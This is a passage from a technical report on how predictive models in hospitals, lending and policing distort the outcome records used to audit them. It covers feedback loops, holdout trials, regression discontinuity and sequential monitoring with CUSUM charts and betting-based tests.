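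| Expected outcomes without treatment | 200 | 200 |
| Patients treated | 800 | 400 |
| Outcomes recorded | 120 | 160 |
| Observed rate | 12% | 16% |

An auditor who checks calibration will conclude that the model overestimates risk in both groups, especially group A. The obvious correction is to lower the scores to 12% for group A and 16% for group B. If the alert threshold is 15%, group A's patients then stop getting alerts and treatment, and their rate of bad outcomes returns to 20%, which means 80 more bad outcomes. Group B's patients still get alerts that staff mostly ignore. Acting on 80% of those alerts would have prevented another 40 bad outcomes, but the auditor can't learn this from the calibration check.

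Checking miss rates doesn't help. Suppose each group also has 100 cases among its unflagged patients, so the true miss rate is 33% in both. The recorded miss rate will be 45% for group A (100 of 220) and 38% for group B (100 of 260), so the model will seem to miss a larger share of cases in group A, the group that benefits from it most.

A significance test wouldn't reveal the problem to the auditor either. With 1,000 flagged patients per group, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 12% and 16% only about 1% of the time.

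The pattern also resembles the Optum result, in which Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Group B's patients really are worse off too, but their scores are accurate and the problem is how staff respond. Raising their scores would do little because they already get alerts.

### When alerts change what gets recorded

An alert can also add cases to the records. For example, doctors test the patients the kidney tool flags and find nearly all the cases among them, so the tool's recorded miss rates are lower than the true ones.

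The tool's true miss rates are 30% in group A and 40% in group B. Suppose tests done for other reasons reveal half of group A's 3,600 unflagged cases within three years, but only a quarter of group B's 400, because group B's patients see doctors less often. The recorded miss rate is then 18% in group A (1,800 of 10,200 recorded cases) and 14% in group B (100 of 700). The tool appears to work better for group B because a larger share of that group's missed patients are still undiagnosed.

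Sepsis has a similar problem, since the Sepsis-3 definition requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and the model flags 60 of them. Without alerts, doctors would order cultures and antibiotics for 70% of the flagged patients and 70% of the unflagged ones. The records would contain 42 flagged cases and 28 unflagged ones, which gives the correct sensitivity of 60%.

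Now suppose alerts raise the share to 95% among the flagged patients, which adds 15 cases. Doctors also order cultures and antibiotics for 20 flagged patients whose organs are failing for another reason, so these patients count as sepsis cases too. The recorded sensitivity rises to 73% (77 of 105). The 12 unflagged patients whom nobody treated don't count as misses because they aren't recorded as having sepsis. If staff ignored the alerts in one group, that group's recorded sensitivity would stay at 60%, and the auditor would see a 13-point gap that came entirely from the doctors' orders.

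Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured for version 2 of the Epic model. Successful treatment causes the opposite error, lowering measured accuracy. Both errors can occur in the same hospital and may partly cancel out.

### When some people's outcomes never reach the records

A lending model's output can determine whether there is any outcome to record. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Data shaped by a lending model may therefore contain only approved loans, as Fybish and Susnjak (2025) note in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of research on such effects. Statisticians call outcomes "selective labels" when they are recorded only for people treated in a certain way.

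Selective labels hide a bank's wrongful rejections. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and 900 in each group would repay it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 500 |
| Approved and repaid | 760 | 475 |
| Default rate in the bank's records | 5% | 5% |
| Rejected but would have repaid | 140 | 425 |
| Share of good applicants rejected | 16% | 47% |

The bank can observe only the first three rows. Its records show the same default rate for both groups, but it turns away applicants who would have repaid three times as often in group B. The bank can see the gap in approval rates, but without repayment data for rejected applicants, it can't tell whether the gap reflects a real difference in risk.

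In bail decisions, unnecessary detentions stay hidden because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have appeared in court. Judges may release some high-scoring defendants for reassuring reasons that the score leaves out, such as a relative's promise to bring them to court. If so, those defendants will do better than the detained ones would have done, and the score will look too harsh. Comparing groups is also harder if judges release high-scoring defendants from one group more readily than from another. The tax researchers avoided a similar problem because the IRS had chosen some returns to audit at random.

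### Why crime records grow where police are sent

Police records are selective too, because officers discover crimes mainly in the places they patrol. Ensign and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when a predictive policing system learns from those discoveries. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) summarize the result in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*. The model uses a Pólya urn, a standard device in probability theory, which works like this in a simple version:

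1. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, colored by neighborhood.
2. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and patrol the neighborhood of that color.
3. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same color.

Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 60% of days in neighborhood A and 40% of days in neighborhood B, so that A has 60% of the crime by that measure. The urn starts with 100 balls for each neighborhood. After about 1,900 patrols, it will have around 800 balls for A and 400 for B, so A will get two-thirds of the patrols. After about 6,300 patrols, A's share will be three-quarters. It keeps rising because each crime discovered in A adds a ball for A, and A has both a higher crime rate and a growing number of patrols. Ensign and colleagues found that even a slight difference in crime rates eventually sends all the police to one area.

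The urn doesn't correct old imbalances, either. If the two neighborhoods have the same crime rate but past patrols left 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's expected share of patrols will stay at 60% indefinitely. New records will seem to confirm the old ones, since about 60% of newly discovered crimes will be in A.

This argument is mathematical, and real police forces differ from the urn. Patrols may deter crime, old records may drop out of the data, and residents report crimes even when no patrol is nearby. Including residents' reports should weaken the loop, although people in some neighborhoods are less willing to call the police. Still, to validate a policing model, an auditor needs to know how much crime officers would have found elsewhere, not only whether they found it where the model sent them.

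### When a prediction brings about its own outcome

A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments may then cause the default it predicted. Similarly, if doctors withhold treatment from patients who a model predicts will do badly, those patients may do badly because they weren't treated. This can improve the model's accuracy, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

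Their main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, and stops treating patients with a poor predicted outlook. Those patients have fast-growing tumors, which respond best to radiotherapy.

In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumors, but when the new policy withholds it from patients with fast-growing ones, only 20 of those patients survive that long. The policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, but the AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

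A change in AUROC therefore has no fixed meaning. If nobody used to get a treatment and the model directs it to high-risk patients, a fall in AUROC is a sign of benefit, because the treatment brings their risk closer to everyone else's. If everyone used to get the treatment and the model restricts it to high-risk patients, a fall is a sign of harm, because risk has risen among the lower-risk patients who lost the treatment. These rules assume a simplified setting with one yes-or-no trait and a stable mix of patients, so a hospital should use them only as a guide.

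Calibration is more informative in this case. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumors, and only 20% now survive. In the same simplified setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after launch only if using it made no difference to outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients whose outcomes didn't depend on it. Good calibration after launch is weak evidence that a model is helping anyone. But poor calibration doesn't show whether the model helped or harmed, and an engineer who recalibrates it by lowering predicted survival to 20% will make the case for withholding radiotherapy look even stronger.

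### Retraining on altered data

Retraining a model on outcomes it influenced can turn one harmful decision into a lasting rule. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The hospital's model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. Such patients no longer get ECMO, and more of them die. Five years later, the hospital retrains the model on these deaths and the prediction drops to 0%. ECMO might have improved enough by then to save some of these patients, but the hospital has no recent cases that would show it.

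Adam and colleagues simulated this kind of loop using the records of 31,269 intensive care patients in Boston, about 10% of whom died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the doctor trusted it, they changed the patient's recorded outcome to death, as if the doctor had withdrawn treatment. They then retrained the model on the altered records. They started with a false-positive rate of 20% and reset the threshold after every update to try to keep it there. On unaltered test data, the model still wrongly predicted death for a growing share of survivors, while its AUROC stayed stable because it ranked patients in much the same order.

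In another of their tests, regular retraining gave the best AUROC when there was no feedback loop. With a loop, the retrained model did worse than one not updated since the 1990s. Training only on the latest data, a common way to keep up with changes in care, made the false-positive rate rise especially fast. The rise was much slower when doctors sometimes overruled the model. The researchers call this a worst-case analysis, and its central assumption is severe, since many patients would survive even if a doctor wrongly expected them to die.

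Retraining can also go wrong when the model helps patients. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated a model that predicts death in intensive care. When doctors prevented a death, the record showed a patient who had signs of danger but survived, so the retrained model underestimated the risk those signs indicate.

In their simulation, doctors prevented only 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted. After one round of retraining, AUROC was 0.74 instead of 0.82. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the model flagged 73% of survivors instead of 56%. This is a large decline for so few changed outcomes. Part of it may come from another assumption, that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died of neglect. The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence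 Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), covered 130,000 admissions and found that the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) after one retraining.

A model can also distort the data for other models. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used a kidney-injury model and later built a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. In the simulation, the first model's alerts prevented between 18 and 185 of these deaths, depending on how well the alerts worked, and the new model was less accurate as a result. An auditor may therefore find altered outcomes in a system's records even if that system has never been used.

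Suppose the hospital in the two-group example retrains its model each year on only the previous year's outcomes. Group A's predicted risk drops to 12%, below the 15% threshold, so its patients get no alerts and their observed rate returns to 20%. The next retraining restores the alerts, and the one after that removes them again. Group B stays at 16% throughout. A yearly audit would show group A doing better in some years and worse in others, although neither group's underlying risk had changed.

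### Recognizing altered data

Overprediction alone doesn't prove there is a feedback loop. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) discusses EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% between 2001 and 2011, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Surgical care had improved, and surgeons may have become more willing to operate on high-risk patients. Models for kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals also increasingly overestimated risk between 2003 and 2012, as the patients and their medications changed.

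A more specific sign is a change among flagged people that doesn't appear among unflagged ones. In this section's first example, the rate of deterioration halved among flagged patients and stayed at 2.2% among the rest. If patients had simply become healthier, both rates would probably have fallen. The comparison requires scores from before launch, which a silent trial provides. Even then, the result isn't conclusive, because a new treatment for high-risk patients could have the same effect.

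To detect changes in recording, the auditor can check whether tests and cultures became more common after launch, and how many recorded cases were first tested only after an alert. Adam and colleagues suggest checking for a sudden rise in the share of recorded cases that the model had flagged. This check would detect both the sepsis problem and predictions that cause their own outcomes, but a model that prevents outcomes lowers that share.

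The most useful record is a log of each alert and what staff did about it. In the two-group example, the auditor could see from the log that staff acted on 80% of alerts in one group and 40% in the other. Vaid and colleagues strongly recommend keeping such logs. Without them, a hospital that wants to exclude altered outcomes from retraining may have to discard the data for every patient the model flagged, and those patients are the most likely to have had the outcome.

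Sometimes the distortion is too small to matter. If staff act on 80% of alerts in one group and 70% in another, and treatment prevents only a tenth of bad outcomes, a true risk of 20% in both groups will appear as 18.4% in the first and 18.6% in the second. Few audits could detect that difference. Alerts distort the records only when they lead to treatment that patients would not otherwise have received, so the effect is small if doctors already know most of what the alerts report. The distortion is also small when the outcome follows too quickly for anyone to intervene.

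Wong and colleagues give two reasons to think the distortion was limited in their study of version 2 of the Epic model. Sepsis rates at all four health systems stayed in line with historical rates after the switch from version 1, and version 1 had already been triggering alerts under the same workflow. This is good evidence that changing versions had little effect on the overall number of recorded cases. It is weaker evidence about the effect of having alerts at all, because version 1 may already have influenced the historical rates. The total could also stay stable while the number of cases in one group changed. Michigan's data included 137 sepsis cases among Black patients, and chance alone could move a count of that size by about 17% in either direction.

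## Study designs that keep outcome data usable

A hospital can avoid much of this distortion if it plans its comparison before launch. The most reliable outcome data come from people whose care the system didn't influence, so the strongest designs withhold its output, either for everyone temporarily or for a few people chosen at random. Weaker designs use existing differences in care and need more assumptions about what would have happened without the system.

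### Silent running before launch

In a silent run, the model scores real patients but nobody sees the scores, so no alert can prompt a test or a treatment. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic sepsis model this way at Mass General Brigham. They also calculated its accuracy week by week and found no drift.

A silent run needs little more than data storage, and it is easy to justify because patients get the care they would have had anyway. But it can't show whether alerts would help anyone, and it ends at launch. It also takes a long time to give useful results for small groups. After five and a half months, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89 for White patients and 0.85 to 0.94 for the smallest racial group. A longer run would narrow that interval, but if the tool works, every patient would have to wait for its benefits. With the kidney tool, a silent run would delay the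 launch by at least three years.

### A random holdout group

After launch, a hospital can keep withholding alerts from a random share of patients, called a holdout group. Random assignment makes these patients similar to everyone else apart from chance, even in ways that nobody recorded. Their outcomes show the risk without alerts, and comparing them with other patients' outcomes shows the alerts' effect.

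MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system, ran a trial of Epic's sepsis model that withheld alerts for about half the patients. Epic has cited the trial in defense of the model. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care or to standard care plus a flag in the patient's record and a message to a pharmacist. According to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, alerts for the standard-care group were silenced, but the system still recorded when each would have appeared.

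The 285 patients with active alerts got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the 313 others. They also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital (a median of 24.1 days versus 22.5). A model that missed most sepsis cases at Michigan could apparently still help when a pharmacist followed up its alerts. But the trial was too small to show much about subgroups, since a group making up a tenth of the patients would have had only about 30 people in each arm.

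In the previous section's two-group example, every flagged patient has a 20% risk without treatment, and staff act on 80% of alerts in group A but only 40% in group B. Suppose the hospital flags 1,000 patients a year in each group and uses a smaller holdout, withholding alerts for a random 5% of these patients. The table shows the expected results after a year.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
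| Patients with alerts | 950 | 950 |
| Observed rate (95% interval) | 12% (10% to 14%) | 16% (14% to 18%) |
| Holdout patients | 50 | 50 |
| Observed rate (95% interval) | 20% (11% to 33%) | 20% (11% to 33%) |

The holdout recovers the true risk in both groups, but with little precision. If the hospital withheld alerts from all 1,000 patients in a group, the interval would be about 4.5 times narrower. The estimated gap between the groups is zero, plus or minus 16 percentage points. Narrowing that margin to 5 points would take about 490 holdout patients in each group, or nearly ten years of data. A 20% holdout would reach that number in two and a half years.

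The holdout also shows that alerts prevent eight bad outcomes per 100 flagged patients in group A but only four in group B, although one year of data could not confirm even the larger effect. Withholding the alerts leads to about four extra bad outcomes a year in group A and two in group B.

A holdout can also correct the kidney tool's miss rates. If doctors working without alerts find the same share of flagged and unflagged cases within each group, the recorded miss rates in the holdout will match the true rates of 30% and 40%, even though many patients remain undiagnosed. A lender can do something similar by approving a small random share of the applicants its model would reject.

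Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, studied how large a holdout should be when its purpose is to retrain a model. They minimize this total cost:

total cost = *k₁n* + *k₂*(*n*) × (*N* − *n*)

*N* is the number of people and *n* is the number held out. The average cost per person is *k₁* without a score and *k₂*(*n*) with a score from a model trained on the *n* people held out. A larger holdout leaves more people without a score but gives everyone else a better one. In theory, with updates at fixed intervals, the holdout only has to grow with the square root of *N*, so a population four times as large needs a holdout only twice as large. However, this calculation minimizes the total cost, and a holdout large enough for the whole population may contain too few people from a small group to correct the model for that group.

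### Staggered introduction across sites

A hospital network can also introduce the system at different sites at different times, ideally in random order. Stanford Hospital introduced an alert for deteriorating patients in one medical unit in January 2021, a second in May and two more in October (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*). Units still waiting for the alert can serve as a comparison for the same months, which helps separate its effect from that of, say, a bad flu season. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* describes a plan for such a study in six units of a 605-bed hospital. Another option is to switch the system on and off, as Leisman, Deng and colleagues did in a trial of sepsis alerts, alternating every seven days for a year (*Effect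 of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*).

With staggered introduction, everyone on a ward works the same way, so doctors are less likely to apply what they learn from the scores to patients in the comparison group. But patients at the same site tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less information. If a network randomizes hospitals with 200 patients each, and 2% of the variation in outcomes is between hospitals, 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 200 patients randomized individually.

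Small groups may also be concentrated at a few sites. If most of group B goes to one hospital, the result for group B depends on when that hospital starts and on anything else that changes there.

Staggering is easiest to justify when the network can't train all its staff at once. But *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) warns that differences between areas can create "postcode lotteries of care". Slow outcomes are also a problem because the comparison ends when the last site starts. If one hospital gets the kidney tool six months after another, the study mostly compares early screening with slightly later screening.

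### Comparing people just above and below the threshold

When an alert depends on a score, patients just above the threshold get an alert and patients just below it don't, although they are almost equally ill. Statisticians call a comparison of the two groups' outcomes a regression discontinuity design. It needs only the scores, the threshold and the outcomes, and nobody has to withhold alerts from patients above the threshold.

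Gallo and colleagues used this design to evaluate Stanford's alert, which was based on the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100. When a patient's score reached 65, the patient's nurse and doctor received an alert with a request to meet and go through a checklist. The researchers fitted one line to the outcomes of patients whose highest score was below 65 and another to the outcomes of those whose highest score was above it. The gap between the lines at 65 estimates the alert's effect.

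Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within seven points of the threshold. The alert was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in emergency team calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests combined (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). Age and other illnesses didn't jump at the threshold, and the researchers found no clear gap in outcomes there before the alerts began. Those checks support the result, but the interval contained zero when the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold. Most of the events counted also depend on staff decisions, and a team that has just discussed a patient might be less likely to call for help even if the patient is no healthier. The estimated change in hospital deaths was close to zero, with an interval of about six percentage points either way.

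The result applies only to patients with scores near 65, and it doesn't give the model's overall miss rate. Only 58 of the patients near the threshold were Black. If precision depended only on the number of patients, the interval for their result would extend about 39 points either way, far too wide to show whether the alert helped them.

### Adjusting for who was treated

If everyone above the threshold gets an alert, an auditor can still learn from the flagged patients whom staff didn't treat. In the two-group example, these are 200 patients in group A and 600 in group B. If staff choose whom to treat without regard to risk, 20% of the untreated patients in each group will have a bad outcome, which is the correct figure. If staff treat sicker patients first, the auditor can give more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. For example, if staff treat 80% of patients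 with certain recorded traits, each untreated patient with those traits counts as five.

This method needs a record of who got treatment and why. Wisconsin gave schools dropout risk scores for their students from 2012 to 2023, but nobody systematically recorded how the schools responded, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Without such records, an auditor can't adjust for the help students received.

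Even good records may omit something staff saw at the bedside and acted on. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a model flagged 2,906 ward patients, and staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of those patients and 2.07% of the others, and the adjusted risk ratio was 0.54 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.88). But these were only about 15 and 31 arrests. The grouping rule may also make the alert look more effective than it was, because a patient who had an arrest before staff could respond might count as untreated, a problem that randomization would have prevented.

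Small groups make adjustment harder. If staff treat nearly everyone in a group, the few untreated patients get very large weights, and one unusual case can change the result.

Detecting a change in a model's accuracy is easier than measuring the accuracy itself. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that an auditor can detect a change by following only untreated patients if either of two conditions holds. One is that treated and untreated patients with the same score and other relevant recorded traits have the same underlying risk. The other is that the difference in risk between untreated patients and patients in general stays constant over time. In the paper's simulations, detection was much slower when doctors treated nearly everyone with a high score and the model had deteriorated mainly for those patients.

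*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares three standards for raising an alarm, using simulated predictions of hospital readmission. The first checks the model's average predictive values, the second checks them separately in chosen subgroups, and the third looks for any subgroup in which the model's predictions are too extreme. Methods that ignored treatment gave erratic results. Among those that accounted for it, the third standard was consistently the most powerful, although an alarm might mean only that the model had been poorly calibrated for some small group from the start.

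Randomizing treatment sped up detection only when the model's errors concerned the treatment doctors rarely chose. It slowed detection when the errors concerned the usual treatment, because fewer patients received that treatment. A hospital should therefore consider which treatment it expects the model to make errors about before it randomizes patients.

### Adding back the outcomes that treatment prevented

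Ansari and colleagues propose a way to estimate a model's true accuracy without a holdout. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the treatment reduces the risk of the outcome, using patient records and adjusting for differences between treated and untreated patients.
2. Multiply that reduction by the share of patients treated, before and after launch. The difference between the two results is the share of patients whose bad outcomes the model prevented.
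3. Add the prevented outcomes back to the observed total.
4. Recalculate sensitivity and PPV. All the added cases are flagged patients, because the method assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts.

In the previous section's first example, the model flagged 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and staff treated all 1,000. Suppose nobody got the treatment before launch. The treatment lowers a patient's risk by 15 percentage points, and 10% of all patients now get it, so using the model prevented outcomes in 1.5% of all patients, or 150 people. Adding these outcomes back brings the PPV back up from 15% to 30% and the sensitivity from 43% to 60%.

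The researchers tested the method on a million simulated patients treated by 100 simulated doctors. In all four scenarios, including one in which another new tool also increased treatment, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones. This is good evidence that the equations work when their assumptions hold, but real data may not meet them. The estimate of the treatment's effect must account for every factor that influences both treatment and outcome, and nobody can verify that it does. The method also handles only one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it doesn't directly fit the Epic sepsis model, which updates its score every few minutes.

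To compare groups, the auditor has to correct each group's rate separately. In the two-group example, the alerts prevented eight bad outcomes per 100 flagged patients in group A and four in group B, and adding these back gives 20% in both. If the auditor instead added the average of six to each group, she would get 18% and 22%. The overall rate would be right, but the false four-point gap would remain.

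### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

An organization may not know whether its predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, describe a test that it can run before it trains a model:

1. Give each person a positive or negative prediction at random.
2. Let staff, or an automated system, respond as usual.
3. Record the outcomes.
4. Test whether outcome rates differ between people with positive and negative predictions.

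If they do, the predictions changed the outcomes, because nothing else distinguishes the two sets of people except chance. For outcome rates *a* and *b*, the paper estimates the number of people needed with each prediction as:

*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

If a positive prediction lowers the rate from 20% to 12%, the formula gives a sample size of about 160 people. But with that many people, the expected result is exactly at the threshold for significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Reaching the usual 80% power requires about 330 people. If a group's rate falls only to 16%, perhaps because staff often ignore alerts about its members, the same power requires about 1,450.

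The researchers tried the test on simulated effects and on data from the fashion website ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some product recommendations at random. They treated an item's position on the page as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a significant effect in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men was so small that the test detected it only 52% of the time, even with samples of 100,000. The two p-values don't establish that men and women responded differently, which would require comparing the two effects directly.

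The test assumes that predictions affect everyone similarly. If they help one group and harm another, the effects can cancel out, so a negative result doesn't prove that predictions have no effect. The paper also doesn't consider outcomes that take a long time to appear. Random predictions are harmless when they decide where clothes appear on a website, but in a hospital they could mislead doctors. A holdout is safer because doctors rely on their own judgment.

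### Is it acceptable to withhold a helpful tool?

The main objection to a holdout is that some people may suffer harm that the tool would have prevented. Ansari and colleagues are especially concerned about permanent holdouts once a tool is part of standard care. Chislett and colleagues describe a dilemma in which withholding a score harms patients if the score improves care, but there is no reason to use the score if it doesn't.

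They think a holdout could be acceptable for SPARRA, a Scottish score that predicts emergency hospital admission over the next year, because the danger isn't immediate and family doctors have plenty of other information. They reject one for the Epic sepsis model, even with consent, because its patients are in immediate danger and may be too ill to consent freely.

MetroHealth had good reason to withhold Epic's sepsis alerts from some patients, because nobody had established that the alerts helped. Withholding a tool is much harder to justify once a trial has shown a benefit. A hospital can limit the harm by keeping the holdout small and temporary, and by setting rules in advance for stopping it early.

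Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing a holdout can also harm people. If a hospital retrains its model on altered outcomes, or never updates it, every later patient may get a less accurate score. This argument is strongest for conditions where usual care is adequate and a missing score does little damage. It doesn't justify leaving a patient in immediate danger without a warning that is known to work.

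Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers often differ from other patients, and some groups may volunteer less. Random selection without consent avoids that bias but could damage trust. A 5% holdout may include too few members of small groups to detect harm, but holding out a larger share of those groups raises a fairness problem because they would bear more of the risk.

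Running the holdout across several hospitals reduces this conflict. Ten hospitals like the one in the example could each withhold alerts from 5% of flagged patients and together reach the 490 holdout patients needed from each group in about a year. About as many patients would go without alerts as in a single hospital over ten years, but patients in both groups would benefit from the answer nine years sooner.

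## Monitoring over time, from outcome records and from individual reports

Once a hospital has reliable outcome data, it will want to check for harm every month instead of waiting years for a single comparison. But each time it runs an ordinary test at the 5% level, it risks a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* shows how the chance of at least one false alarm grows when researchers repeatedly compare two equally good treatments as a trial's data accumulate.

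| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% |

Testing a growing dataset ten times at the 5% level gives a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. This is lower than the 40% chance from ten tests on separate datasets, because each test reuses the earlier data. An auditor who checks one group monthly for four years still has almost a one-in-three chance of a false alarm, and if she never stops checking, she will eventually get one. A clinical trial can fix the number of tests in advance and use a stricter significance level for each. A hospital rarely knows how long it will use a model, so it needs a method that allows open-ended checking.

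### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running score that rises with each bad outcome and falls with each good one. Hospitals often use these charts to monitor surgeons. To follow a sepsis model's miss rate in one group, the auditor chooses an acceptable rate, *θ₀*, and a higher rate that she wants to detect, *θ₁*. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the rule for updating the score after each case:

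new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + *W*)

*W* = ln(*θ₁*/*θ₀*) if the model missed the case

*W* = ln[(1 − *θ₁*)/(1 − *θ₀*)] if the model caught it

With miss rates of 30% and 40%, a miss adds 0.288 to the score and a caught case subtracts 0.154. The ratio is close to two to one, so the auditor can add 2 for a miss and subtract 1 for a caught case. She raises an alarm when the score reaches a set limit. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that the score never falls below zero because a long run of good results would otherwise delay the detection of a later decline.

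The choice of limit is a trade between speed and false alarms. The table shows averages for the two-to-one scoring, starting from zero.

| Limit | Cases until a false alarm, if the true miss rate is 30% | Cases until an alarm, if the true miss rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89 | 32 |
| 20 | 513 | 79 |
| 30 | 1,864 | 129 |

The right limit depends on the size of the group. Mass General Brigham recorded about 90 sepsis cases a month among Black patients and 6.5 in its smallest racial group. With a limit of 20, the auditor would detect a 40% miss rate among Black patients in under a month, but she would also get a false alarm about every six months. With a limit of 30, she would get a false alarm only every 21 months, but detection would take about six weeks. In the smallest group, a true alarm would take a year even with a limit of 20, while false alarms would come only every six or seven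 years. The auditor might set a lower limit for that group, accepting more false alarms to get a faster warning.

When the outcome is death, the score should also allow for how ill each patient was. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* does this for heart surgery. On a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, for a patient with a 2.5% risk of dying, death adds 0.67 to the score and survival subtracts 0.02. For a patient with a 54% risk, death adds only 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. If the auditor uses an AI system's predictions as the risks, the chart tests whether a group's outcomes are worse than the system predicts.

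Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, used CUSUM charts to track a mammography model's performance across batches of images. They simulated a change by altering one subgroup's share of each batch, and the charts quickly detected the resulting drop in performance. But a chart of average performance can raise an alarm because more patients come from a group for which the model has always performed poorly, even if it has not become worse for anyone. It can also hide harm to a small group, as the kidney network's overall miss rate did, so the auditor needs a separate chart for each group.

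Roy and colleagues charted the gap in error rates between simulated patients with commercial insurance and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. They simulated 16 diseases in three populations, and partway through each of the 48 runs they made the model start missing many more cases in the uninsured and Medicaid group. They set the alarm limit at four, six or eight times the normal variation.

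| Limit | Changes detected | Average delay, in patients | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 41 of 48 | 1,800 | 59 |
| 6 times | 40 of 48 | 3,000 | 27 |
| 8 times | 38 of 48 | 3,400 | 11 |

The delays cover only the changes that the chart detected, so they understate the drawback of a strict limit. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. That second population had the noisiest early data, which gave it the highest limit. Three simulated populations are too few to show how often such differences would occur in practice, but the result is a good reason for a hospital to set limits from its own data instead of copying another hospital's.

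### Betting against "no harm"

The CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm. A different kind of sequential test can limit the chance of ever getting one, however often the auditor looks. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) describes the idea behind it, which is to treat evidence against a hypothesis as a gambler's winnings.

Suppose the auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the model will miss each new sepsis case. The odds are fair if the true miss rate is 30%. After each case, she updates her money:

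new money = old money × [1 + *λ*(*x* − 0.30)]

Here *x* is 1 for a miss and 0 for a caught case, and *λ* is the size of the bet. The best *λ* if the true miss rate is 40% is 0.476, which multiplies her money by 4/3 after a miss and by 6/7 after a caught case. If the miss rate is really 30%, she breaks even on average, because 0.3 × 4/3 + 0.7 × 6/7 = 1, and if it is lower, she loses money on average.

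A gambler who can't expect to gain has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The auditor can therefore check her money after every case, for as long as she likes, and raise an alarm when it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) gives the general rule of stopping as soon as the running product reaches one divided by the acceptable false-alarm rate.

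The table follows both methods through the same eight cases.

| Case | Result | CUSUM score | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | 0 | $0.86 |
| 2 | Missed | 2 | $1.14 |
| 3 | Caught | 1 | $0.98 |
| 4 | Missed | 3 | $1.31 |
| 5 | Missed | 5 | $1.74 |
| 6 | Caught | 4 | $1.49 |
| 7 | Caught | 3 | $1.28 |
| 8 | Missed | 5 | $1.71 |

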